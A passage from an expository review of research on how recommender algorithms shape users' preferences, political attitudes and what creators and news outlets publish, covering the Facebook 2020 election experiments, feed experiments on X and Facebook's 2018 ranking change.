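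The budget therefore counts a lasting change again at every step. That makes sense if a lasting change matters more than a passing one, but one good lesson early on could use up the whole budget. Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the distance from the baseline, so even a very slow drift would eventually reach it.

They sketch the constraint but don't test it experimentally, and they leave open how large the budget should be, how to measure distance and which baseline to use. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor. They also concede that comparison with no intervention works badly for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction, who might need more influence.

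### Which changes are unwanted

Penalties and budgets both discourage departures from some reference. But people also change when they learn something or acquire a taste. A music service that gradually introduces a listener to jazz until she loves it has shifted her preferences, and she may be grateful for the change.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, object to Carroll and colleagues' use of a random feed as the reference. They call the general idea of penalising the wrong kind of shift in preferences promising, but argue that no causal analysis can distinguish a welcome shift from an unwelcome one without information about which preferences the user wants to have.

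A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences. For example, someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them, to avoid missing out on mushroom dishes. A recommender that gave this person a taste for mushrooms would benefit them, but one that gave a reluctant gambler a stronger taste for betting would not benefit the gambler, even if both preferences shifted by the same amount.

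People also care about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) that learning and deliberate self-development are acceptable, while manipulation and induced addiction are not, even if the person approves of the resulting preference. They add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary one. For example, someone who vaguely wishes they liked opera may not want a feed full of it.

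These distinctions work best when the user has a settled view before she starts using the recommender, and less well when her view changes along with her tastes. Once Bob believes the conspiracy theories, he wants the system to keep showing them to him, even if he later stops believing them. Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but they accept that a recommender could try to change meta-preferences too.

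One proposal is to ask users for consent before showing a recommendation that would change them, much as film ratings warn viewers about a film's content. This would respect the user's current view, but the system would need to predict the change accurately enough to describe it. People may also struggle to judge a taste they have never had.

Carroll and colleagues tried in 2024 to settle the question formally by comparing eight objectives for a system whose users can change. Counting only a user's final preferences allows the system to do almost anything to her as long as she approves afterwards, while counting only her initial preferences allows it to prevent her from ever changing her mind. The researchers also propose a cautious rule under which the system may act only if every version of the user would do at least as well as without it, which rules out any action in Bob's case.

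They argue that mathematics alone can't decide which changes in users are acceptable, because the same numbers can describe a change that seems harmful and one that seems desirable. A child may hate piano lessons at first and value them later, and many parents would think the early unhappiness worth it. Somebody has to judge which changes are legitimate, and a company that optimises engagement without considering the question is in effect treating them all as legitimate.

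### Long horizons on real platforms

Companies train recommenders for long-term results. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that YouTube, Meta and others had led notable work on reinforcement learning for recommendation, which had significantly improved real-world performance. *RecoMind* (2025) describes a way to convert existing recommenders to reinforcement learning. One reason it gives is that ranking for immediate reactions can make a feed repetitive and narrow, against users' interests. It reports improvements within a single session, which it treats as a step towards longer-term optimisation.

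*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) explains why it is difficult for Pinterest, a platform where users collect images, to train its recommendation system directly on whether people return. Returns are rare and delayed, and it is hard to tell which recommendation caused them. Full reinforcement learning also needs a lot of data and requires choosing among an enormous number of possible recommendations.

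The company therefore looked for early signs that someone would come back more often. Its researchers took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and tried to predict who would be active on at least three days in each of the next two. About 4% became that active. The best signs were saving Pins, moving from one related Pin to the next and exploring several subjects in depth. Skimming many subjects was a bad sign after the researchers adjusted for how much people had seen.

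Pinterest then added rewards based on these signs to its ranking. A Pin can earn credit for saves, downloads and screenshots later in the session, but the later they come, the less credit it gets. A Pin loses credit when people open it and leave within a second. Wang and colleagues report consistent gains in engagement and retention in live experiments. Pinterest now uses the method in its home feed, related Pins, search and notifications.

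Pinterest chose its rewards because they predicted whether occasional visitors would become regular ones, which is a long way from planning thirty steps to polarise a reader. But people may come back more because they find more of what they already wanted, or because the service has changed what they want.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. The later study by Kasirzadeh and Evans used simulated users, and Kanwal and Tran's proposal is theoretical. To test for tampering on a live platform, researchers would have to compare long- and short-horizon versions of the system and measure what users want independently of what the feed offers them.

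## Effects on political opinion

Researchers have tested whether feeds change people's politics by altering real users' feeds and then asking them what they think, because this can't be tested on simulated readers. The largest experiments of this kind, on Facebook and Instagram in 2020, found no effect on political attitudes. Two later experiments on X found effects, but on different attitudes.

Researchers measure political opinion in several ways. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Surveys usually measure it by asking people to rate each party, or its supporters, from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Issue polarization is the gap between the two sides' positions on policy. A person can also become more conservative or more liberal on a single question, such as immigration, without liking either party any more or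 less.

### Three changes to Facebook

Around the 2020 presidential election, researchers at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with academics on a series of experiments. Meta could not block any findings and did not pay the academics. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, the researchers altered the feeds of people who had agreed to take part, and they surveyed these people about their politics before and after the election.

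Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, with samples of 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Participants who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the average American user, while those switched to the chronological feed spent 37% more. The switch therefore cut time on the platforms by about a fifth.

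A second experiment, also with about 23,000 people, removed reshares, which are posts that users pass on from other accounts. The third included 23,377 Facebook users. For about half of them, Facebook moved everything from like-minded friends, pages and groups further down the feed, whether or not it was about politics. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of the third experiment. The figures for the first two come from the Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023).

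| Change to the Facebook feed | Changes in what people saw | Effect on political attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | Political posts +15%, posts from untrustworthy sources +69%, uncivil posts −43% | None detected |
| No reshares | Political news down by more than half, content from untrustworthy sources −31% | None detected |
| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | Like-minded sources' share of the feed down from 54% to 36% | None detected |

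Compared with Facebook's usual ranked feed, the chronological feed was more civil and contained more posts from moderate friends, but it was more political. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* points out that it also showed people more political content from their own side.

Removing reshares left people knowing less about the news. In *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) call the decrease clear within their sample but are less sure that it applies to all users. It probably occurred because, although reshares spread some misinformation, more of them come from trustworthy sources than untrustworthy ones.

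In the third experiment, posts from the other side rose from 21% to 28% of the feed, replacing fewer than half of the missing like-minded posts. Posts from politically neutral sources rose from 26% to 36%. People also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw, and less often to those from the other side.

### How small the effects were

The null results are precise. For affective polarization, the margin of error was about ±0.03 SD in each of the three experiments. Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political attitudes, and seven of their estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth was how closely people's votes and views of the candidates matched their ideology. The match was 0.056 SD closer, the opposite of what critics of echo chambers would expect. The researchers rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on all eight. They also tested 272 effects in subgroups, such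 as people with extreme views or little digital experience, and none was statistically significant.

But the change in people's political reading may have been small too. On a typical day, a user in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources. A treated user saw 92 like-minded posts, or 51 fewer. Political posts made up about 7% of a typical American user's feed and 13.5% of the average participant's feed in the chronological experiment. If the share of political posts was similar among the 51 missing posts, the treatment removed roughly four to seven like-minded political posts a day, and participants could still hear about politics from television and their families.

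Nyhan and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the null results. Another is that persuasion is hard, especially during a bitter presidential campaign when most people have made up their minds. They also note that they reduced like-minded content because increasing it might have harmed participants. Adding such content might polarize people more than removing it depolarizes them.

### Emergency changes during the experiment

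During the chronological-feed experiment, Meta altered the algorithmic feed that the control group used. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The published study did not mention these changes.

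Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of news articles from more than a thousand outlets. From election day until early March 2021, untrustworthy outlets' share of those views was about 24% lower than usual. The earlier study had reported that the algorithmic feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one. Part of that protection was temporary, but readers could easily have concluded that Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation.

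A rough calculation suggests that the emergency measures could explain a little under half of the gap. Suppose that 100 posts in a chronological feed came from untrustworthy sources, compared with 59 in an algorithmic feed of the same length. If the measures had cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them. The algorithmic feed would still have contained 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, instead of 41% less.

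This is probably near the upper end of what the measures could explain, because they covered only a little over half of the experiment. The two studies also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets, while the experiment counted every post from accounts with two or more reports against them. Some of the measures may not have contributed to the 24% fall at all, since the public doesn't know exactly when most of them took effect or what they did.

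The researchers who ran the experiment acknowledged in their article that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That general caution is fair, but readers could not tell from it that the ranking changed halfway through the experiment.

The criticism is weaker against the null results on attitudes. People with the chronological feed saw much more untrustworthy content than the control group, whatever the reason, but their attitudes were no different. The experiment still can't rule out that Facebook's ordinary ranking polarizes people, because the control group had a toned-down version of that ranking for much of the time.

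### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook experiments all took something away from people who had been using the algorithmic feed. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of switching the algorithm on as well as off. In the summer of 2023, working without X's cooperation, the researchers recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov and asked which of X's two feeds they normally used. They then assigned each person at random to the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people.

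Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, which is X's default, and 24% used the chronological one. Random assignment therefore created four groups. The table shows each group's average answers on three topics from the survey at the end of the experiment. The first column measures how much people prioritized policy issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime. The second gives the share who thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, and the third gives the share who did not have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

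| Feed before → feed during the experiment | Republican priorities | Trump investigations unacceptable | Anti-Zelensky sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological → chronological | 37.8% | 19.6% | 33.4% |
| Chronological → algorithmic | 42.5% | 25.2% | 40.9% |
| Algorithmic → algorithmic | 43.3% | 23.4% | 41.0% |
| Algorithmic → chronological | 44.3% | 22.4% | 40.2% |

Turning the algorithm on made people's answers more conservative on all three. Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current news into an index, which rose by 0.12 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.04 to 0.21. The differences on individual questions were between 5 and 7 percentage points.

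Turning the algorithm off changed none of these attitudes. The combined index moved by 0.02 SD, slightly in the conservative direction, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal close to 0.12 SD. After seven weeks, people who had switched to the algorithm answered much like those who had used it throughout.

Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization. Participants became more conservative on particular issues in the news without feeling closer to the Republicans or more hostile to the Democrats. The shift seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, but the sample is too small to test this reliably.

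### New accounts that stay in the feed

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm introduces people to accounts they then choose to follow, and that these accounts stay in their feeds when the algorithm is turned off. To see what the algorithm promotes, they had some participants run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
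|---|---|---|
| News outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The two feeds differed most clearly in news. After adjusting for differences between users, the researchers found that posts from news outlets were 58% less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Conservative posts were about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3% more common, although liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed.

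The researchers also collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed after the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The increase was largest for accounts of conservative activists, at 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm did not change how likely people were to follow liberal accounts or news outlets.

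These new follows could keep influencing what someone sees. The researchers found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm than in those of people who had not. The algorithm doesn't choose posts for the chronological feed, so the difference must come from whom people follow. This would explain why turning the algorithm off has so little effect, since long-time users have already followed the accounts it promoted and continue to read them.

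However, the algorithm's choices can't be the whole explanation. Measured in percentage points, the algorithm promoted liberal activists slightly more than conservative ones, yet only conservative activists gained followers. Something about the users or the accounts must also have mattered. Perhaps people who used the chronological feed already knew the liberal activists they wanted to follow, or the conservative activists were better at attracting followers that summer.

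### How strong the evidence from X is

A randomised comparison measured the effect of turning the algorithm on, so the result doesn't depend on any theory about the new accounts people followed. But the comparison included only the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, divided into two groups of about 600. The margin of error for the effect on Republican priorities runs from 0.7 to 8.7 percentage points, so the true effect could be very small or nearly twice the estimate.

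These people had also rejected X's default. They were somewhat older, more often white and better educated, and they used X more for serious news. The researchers reweighted the sample so that the two starting groups matched on such characteristics, and the results held. But they could not measure everything that leads someone to choose a chronological feed. A person who likes to control what they read might react more strongly to an unfamiliar feed, or might have more new accounts left to discover. Differences between the two groups could therefore partly explain why turning the algorithm on had a different effect from turning it off.

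The evidence that the algorithmic feed changed opinions by leading people to follow new accounts is weaker than the evidence that it changed them at all. Only 556 of the follow lists belong to people who began on the chronological feed. In groups this small, the rise from 8.0% to 11.7% amounts to about ten people. The researchers also did not randomise whom participants followed, so they can't show that the new accounts changed opinions. Posts in the algorithmic feed could have done so directly.

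The experiment also didn't turn the algorithm on and then off again for the same person. The idea that its effects last is an inference from long-time users, whose views didn't change when they left the algorithmic feed. To test this, researchers would need to return people to a chronological feed after seven weeks with the algorithm and survey them again later. Many users of the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic default before turning it off. If its effects lasted indefinitely, these users should already have had some of them, unless the algorithm had changed in the meantime.

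X is an unusual platform, and the 2023 experiment took place at an unusual time for it. Elon Musk had bought the company in autumn 2022, though he didn't endorse Trump until a year after the experiment. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* had found that the ranking favoured right-wing content before he took over, so the tilt may not reflect Musk's wishes. X has since replaced the ranking system, and the experiment can't show which way the new one pushes users.

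### Moving hostile posts up and down

The Facebook experiments and the one on X compared whole feeds, which differ in many ways at once. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one kind of post. They used a language model to check political posts for eight warning signs, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. They treated a post as hostile if it had at least four.

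In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their "For You" feed as it loaded. For the first three days of the study, the extension didn't change the feed. For the last seven days, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group, whose feeds stayed as they were.

Hostile posts normally made up 10.6% of participants' feeds. Moving them down reduced the number people saw by 91%, and adding more raised it by 23%. The day after the study ended, participants who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 points warmer on a 100-point scale than their control group did, while those who had seen more rated it 2.5 points colder than theirs did. The uncertainty ranges were wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 points for the warming and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the cooling,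 so either effect could be tiny. But the effects were in opposite directions, as expected if hostile posts are the cause, and short surveys inside the feed gave similar results.

Piccardi and colleagues compare these effects to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The comparison conveys the size of the effects, but it doesn't show that a week of calmer posts undoes three years of polarization, because the researchers surveyed people only one day later and don't know how long the warmth lasted. The emotional effects seem to have faded quickly. People reported about 5 points less anger while scrolling through the calmer feed, but in the survey afterward, their reports of how they had felt that week did not differ significantly from the control group's.

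The two changes had effects of about the same size on warmth, although they differed greatly in scale. The average participant saw 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. Removing 91% of the hostile posts meant about 15 fewer a day, while increasing them by 23% added only about 4. Adding hostile posts may have more effect than removing them, as Nyhan and colleagues suspected of like-minded posts, but the margins of error are so wide that chance could also explain the result. The added posts also came from other participants' feeds, so some may have been more jarring than those X would have picked for that person.

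Most participants (74%) said they had noticed no change in their experience of X, so probably few gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The reordering did not significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted. But with around 1,200 participants, the study could have missed a small drop in engagement, which may matter a great deal to the company.

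### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used bots to study what YouTube recommends, so they could not measure how recommendations affect people's opinions. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, ran three experiments with a total of 7,851 people to test whether a more slanted recommender would influence viewers' opinions. They built a website that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos about gun control or the minimum wage.

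Participants answered questions about their views and came back a week later to watch videos. Each watched up to five, choosing every video after the first from four recommendations. A "balanced" version of the site offered equal numbers of videos from both sides. A "slanted" version mostly offered videos that agreed with the one just watched, and did so more strongly than YouTube itself. Afterwards, participants answered the questions again.

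The slanted recommendations changed which videos people chose and how much time they spent on the site. But an afternoon of exposure had little effect on their opinions about the two policies or on affective polarization.

Liu and colleagues say their experiments don't rule out YouTube as a radicalizing force, since they tested neither long exposure nor people who might be especially susceptible. Both groups also watched videos on the same subject, so any effect that both versions of the site had on viewers would cancel out in the comparison. The experiments therefore measured the added effect of slanted recommendations, which may well be smaller than the effect of watching political videos at all.

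### Why the experiments disagree

The experiments differ in at least five ways that might explain their results: the direction of the change, the attitudes measured, the platform and period, the length of exposure, and whether the change targeted particular content. No study varied all of these separately, but comparing the studies helps narrow down the possible explanations.

Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* that removing a cause need not undo its effect. They compare the Facebook experiments to asking long-time users of Duolingo, a language-learning app, to stop for a week. The users' fluency would hardly change, but that wouldn't show that the app had taught them nothing. They see the X experiment of 2023 as a very good illustration of this. It is the best evidence available, because it tested both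 turning the algorithm on and turning it off, on the same platform, in the same period and with the same questions. But the two changes were tested on different people, so the difference in results can't be attributed with confidence to whether the algorithm was turned on or off.

Piccardi and colleagues also found that removing hostile posts can change the feelings of people who already use the algorithmic feed. A week with fewer of these posts made their participants feel warmer towards the other side. Feelings about a party may depend on what people have just read, whereas they may keep an opinion about Ukraine until they have a reason to revise it.

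The choice of measure could also matter because measures of polarization can miss a change that pushes everyone the same way. Suppose a feed moves all its users 0.1 SD to the right. Conservatives' positions then fit their ideology better and liberals' fit theirs worse, so in an evenly divided sample, the average fit doesn't change. Nyhan and colleagues scored policy views by this kind of fit, whereas Gauthier and colleagues scored them on a scale from liberal to conservative. Nyhan and colleagues' measure would therefore have been poor at detecting a shift to one side, though there is no particular reason to think the changes to Facebook caused one.

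Differences between the platforms are harder to dismiss. About half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues recorded on X were political, compared with 13.5% on Facebook and 5.3% on Instagram in the chronological-feed experiment. The studies classified posts differently, but the gap is too large for that to explain. Any change that affects political posts therefore affects much more of what people read on X. Facebook's users were also in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, while participants in the 2023 experiment answered questions about a war and criminal cases that were still developing.

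Length of exposure doesn't explain the pattern. The Facebook experiments lasted three months and found no effect, seven weeks on X changed opinions but not affective polarization, and one week of reordered posts changed feelings about the other party. Only the study by Liu and colleagues was short enough for its length to be an obvious reason it found no effect. All these periods are short compared with the ten or fifteen years many people have spent on social media, so the experiments provide little evidence about effects that build up over that much time.

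Only Piccardi and colleagues found a change in feelings towards the other party, perhaps because their experiment targeted the material most likely to make people angry at their opponents. The Facebook experiments changed many things about the feed but removed relatively little of this material.

| Experiment | Type of post | Share of feed without the change | Share with the change | Affective polarization |
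|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, chronological feed | Uncivil | 3.2% | 1.8% | No change detected |
| Facebook, fewer like-minded sources | Uncivil | 3.2% | 2.8% | No change detected |
| X, hostile posts moved down | Hostile political | 10.6% | About 1% | 2.1 points warmer towards the other party |

An uncivil post isn't necessarily political, so the rows are not strictly comparable, but the difference in dose is large. If ratings of the other party have an SD of about 20 points, a 2-point effect is 0.1 SD, which the Facebook experiments would easily have detected, so imprecision can't explain the contrast. Milli and colleagues found that tweets chosen by the engagement ranking left readers feeling worse about the other side immediately afterwards, which also suggests that the content of posts matters more than how like-minded their sources are.

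The evidence suggests that changing a feed can shift political attitudes within weeks if the feed is heavily political and the change alters much of what people read about the subject. The effects are around a tenth of a standard deviation. Broad changes to less political feeds have had no detectable effect. This explanation fits all the results, but it relies on only two experiments that found an effect, both on X and neither large.

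### When everyone's feed changes

All of these experiments changed some people's feeds and left everyone else's alone. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that this tends to make effects look smaller than they are. Somebody with a chronological feed still sees what friends have reshared, and those friends found much of it through the algorithm, so the switch removes only part of the algorithm's influence. People also influence one another, so changing a whole country's feeds could have effects that no experiment on scattered individuals would detect.

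In an American experiment, Facebook let users announce that they had voted and showed them how many others had done so. The message led directly to about 60,000 extra votes. Friends of the people who saw it cast another 280,000, so a study of the direct effect alone would have missed more than four-fifths of the total.

The argument is a good reason not to take the null results as proof that social media has no political effects. But it doesn't show that the effects are large, since researchers would also get estimates near zero if the true effect were zero. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that some experiments overestimate effects. In the United States, affective polarization had been rising since the late 1970s, long before social media existed. Between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew most among the groups least likely to use the internet.

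Nobody outside a platform can change everyone's feed, so *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello, 2026) simulates the change. It models how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model estimates which posts each user saw, based on what similar users had retweeted and how often each account posted. The other part estimates whether the user retweeted them. The simulation then replaces the platform's ranking with a chronological feed for some or all users.

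When every simulated user had a chronological feed, they retweeted slightly less but spread their attention over more accounts. The audiences of different politicians and outlets also overlapped more in every simulated month. An experiment that surveys individuals could not have measured this overlap, because it is a property of the whole network. Simulated campaigns to make users more careful about misinformation left the separation between audiences essentially unchanged.

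The model reproduced the ups and downs in real engagement well (a correlation of 0.86) and those in the separation between audiences moderately well (0.61), though it overstated how separate audiences were. It doesn't include opinions, so more overlap between audiences doesn't necessarily mean less polarization. It also keeps the posts by politicians and news outlets the same as under the old ranking, whereas many of them would probably notice that different posts were doing well and adjust what they wrote.

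## Effects on what gets produced and which issues get attention

The Italian Twitter simulation assumed that politicians and news outlets would keep posting the same things after the ranking changed. In practice, people who post for a living track how many people their posts reach. If a campaign manager's attack on an opponent reaches ten times as many people as her post about bus lanes, she will probably write more attacks. If other campaigns do the same, the mix of posts changes for everyone, including people who never open an algorithmic feed.

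Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, describes engagement ranking as a "selection environment". Posts that rank well get seen, their authors learn to make more like them, and other kinds become rarer. Misleading posts can become more common this way even if nobody believes them, as long as people react to them and their authors notice.

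Clementson uses this idea to explain why findings about individual beliefs are so mixed. The experiments on Facebook and X tested whether a ranked feed changes the person reading it, and the effect seems to vary with the platform, population and timing. Even where the experiments found no effect on readers, ranking may have changed what there is to read. The null results are therefore compatible with serious harm, but this possibility isn't evidence of it. To demonstrate harm, researchers have to show that producers respond to ranking by making something worse.

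Ordinary users seem to learn the same way campaign managers do. *From likes to trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) argues that people quickly discover which posts bring likes, and that attention-grabbing posts do so even when inaccurate. Almost all the users in the studies said they valued accuracy. When the researchers added a reward for accurate posts, people shared less misinformation and engagement held up.

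### When creators specialise

Economists and computer scientists have modelled creators as competitors for places in a feed. In the model by Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, every user and every item is a list of numbers, as in matrix factorisation. For a film, the numbers might be its amounts of comedy and drama. The platform multiplies each number by the user's taste for that quality, adds up the results, and recommends the item with the highest total. Each producer makes one item and earns:

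profit = number of users who get the item as their recommendation − (size of the item)^β

The size of an item stands for its quality. In the simplest version, size is √(comedy² + drama²). The exponent β, which is at least 1, sets how steeply costs rise with quality. Copies are free, so the cost doesn't depend on how many people consume the item.

Suppose half the users care only about comedy and half only about drama. A film that scores 1 with both groups has a size of √2. Alternatively, two films could each score 1 with a different group and cost 1 each.

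| β | Cost of one film for both groups | Cost of two specialised films |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |

When β is low, it is cheap to please everyone with one film, and all the producers can settle on the same blend of comedy and drama. When β is high, being good at both is too expensive and they specialise. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that for two equally large groups of users, the switch comes at:

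β* = 2 / (1 − cos θ)

Here θ is the angle between the two groups' tastes. If the groups have nothing in common, θ is 90 degrees and the threshold is 2, as in the table. The threshold is 4 at 60 degrees and rises without limit as the tastes converge. It does not depend on the number of producers. When all producers make the same blend, competition drives expected profit to zero, but specialists can face little enough competition to make a profit.

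The model explains how personalised recommendations could produce either a varied market or a uniform one. It explains less about outrage, because it assumes that the platform knows users' tastes perfectly and that those tastes never change. But producers in the model compete on the platform's estimate of what users value. If that estimate counted angry replies as a sign of value, producers would have a reason to supply posts that provoke them.

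A platform can also use its recommendations to encourage creators to make better content. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that can do this in two ways. It can exclude items below a minimum quality, and it can show an item to people who would rather have skipped it. The larger audience gives creators a reason to make something better, which benefits keener viewers. The platform does this to earn more from advertising, so its choices may not be the best ones for viewers.

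### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook reorganised its News Feed around "meaningful social interactions". *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a *Wall Street Journal* investigation based on internal documents, describes the point system the company used to measure success. A like counted for one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text for five, and a significant comment or reshare for 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

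Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users' well-being and predicted that they would spend less time on the site. Internal memos show a second motive. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen throughout 2017, and staff feared that people would eventually stop using Facebook. In the company's August 2018 tests, time spent fell as predicted, the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved.

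In April 2019 two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative, and that the team explicitly attributed the shift to Facebook's new ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They claimed they tried to avoid such attacks, but said "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India made similar complaints, and some European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

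Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, emailed Facebook in autumn 2018 to complain that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". A BuzzFeed list of things white people are supposedly guilty of saying had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them from people arguing about race, while its posts about self-care and animals did poorly.

All of this testimony comes from sources with a stake in the matter. A political party that runs a nasty campaign may be glad to blame an algorithm, the 80% is a single team's estimate of its own output, and BuzzFeed was losing traffic. But Facebook's own data scientists took the complaints seriously in memos they didn't expect to see published, and similar accounts came from several countries. A Facebook spokesman told the *Journal* that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which had been growing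 for decades. That is a fair point about social divisions, but it doesn't address whether parties changed what they posted.

The effect on publishers' traffic is less certain than headlines suggested. Hagey and Horwitz report that traffic fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News and 46% at Breitbart between the second half of 2017 and the first half of 2018, but these comparisons have no control group. In *Algorithms and Online News*, Chiou and Tucker (2025) compared visits from Facebook to 136 news sites with visits from Twitter, their control. They found no measurable loss from the January change. Their margin of error runs from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 14%, and their data end in March 2018, so they could have missed a moderate or slow decline.

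They did find a fall of about 14% after a less famous change in December 2017, though it was only borderline statistically significant. In that change, Facebook demoted "engagement bait" (posts that openly beg for likes, shares or votes). Newer sites lost more, and sites that were better at attracting traffic from search engines recovered faster. Some publishers are apparently better than others at adapting to a ranking, and rule changes favour them.

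The Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change* draws on 21 interviews at 12 European newspapers and broadcasters. Many were frustrated by Facebook's constant changes and the lack of revenue, but they did not find leaving attractive and still put most of their social media effort into the platform.

In the United States, Facebook users shared local Republican parties' posts twice as much as local Democratic parties' posts in 2019, although the Democrats posted more often (UPI, 2022). The researchers said they couldn't establish the cause without access to the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*. Shares measure how audiences responded, so the figures don't show that either party changed what it wrote.

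### Newspapers before and after a change

Newspapers are useful for testing whether producers adapt to Facebook's ranking, because the ranking doesn't affect their print editions. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs (2023) used German papers' print editions as a benchmark for their Facebook posts. They found that the political viewpoints in each paper's posts became more varied after Facebook changed its ranking in December 2013 and August 2014 to favour high-quality news over uninformative posts. The concentration of viewpoints fell by about half a standard deviation. So producers can respond to ranking in ways that most people would welcome.

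*Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) studied a change in the other direction. On 19 July 2022 Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in people's feeds, partly by giving less weight to comments and shares on political posts. Shen matched Facebook posts by major American newspapers to the print headlines of the same articles and scored both for slant by their use of phrases that Democrats or Republicans favour in Congress.

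Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline went with an extra 0.71 points of difference between the headline and the post. In the three weeks afterwards, the figure was 0.41. Average views per post fell by about a quarter, but the number of posts and the rate at which viewers commented or shared did not change. Readers' tastes apparently stayed the same, so the change in the newspapers' behaviour is good evidence that newsrooms respond to ranking.

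It is weaker evidence that they became more moderate. Shen also calculated that for each point of slant in a story's print headline, the slant of its Facebook post rose from 0.34 to 0.62 points after the announcement. The papers seem to have stopped rewriting their headlines for Facebook, which brought the posts closer to print without making them more neutral.

The slant score is also crude. It rates a *New York Times* post about a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" as strongly left-wing and the print headline about "Dismantling the Care Act" as perfectly neutral, though few readers would see much difference between them. Online editors may spell out a law's full name simply to help people find the article through a search engine.

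### Following the ranking or following the audience

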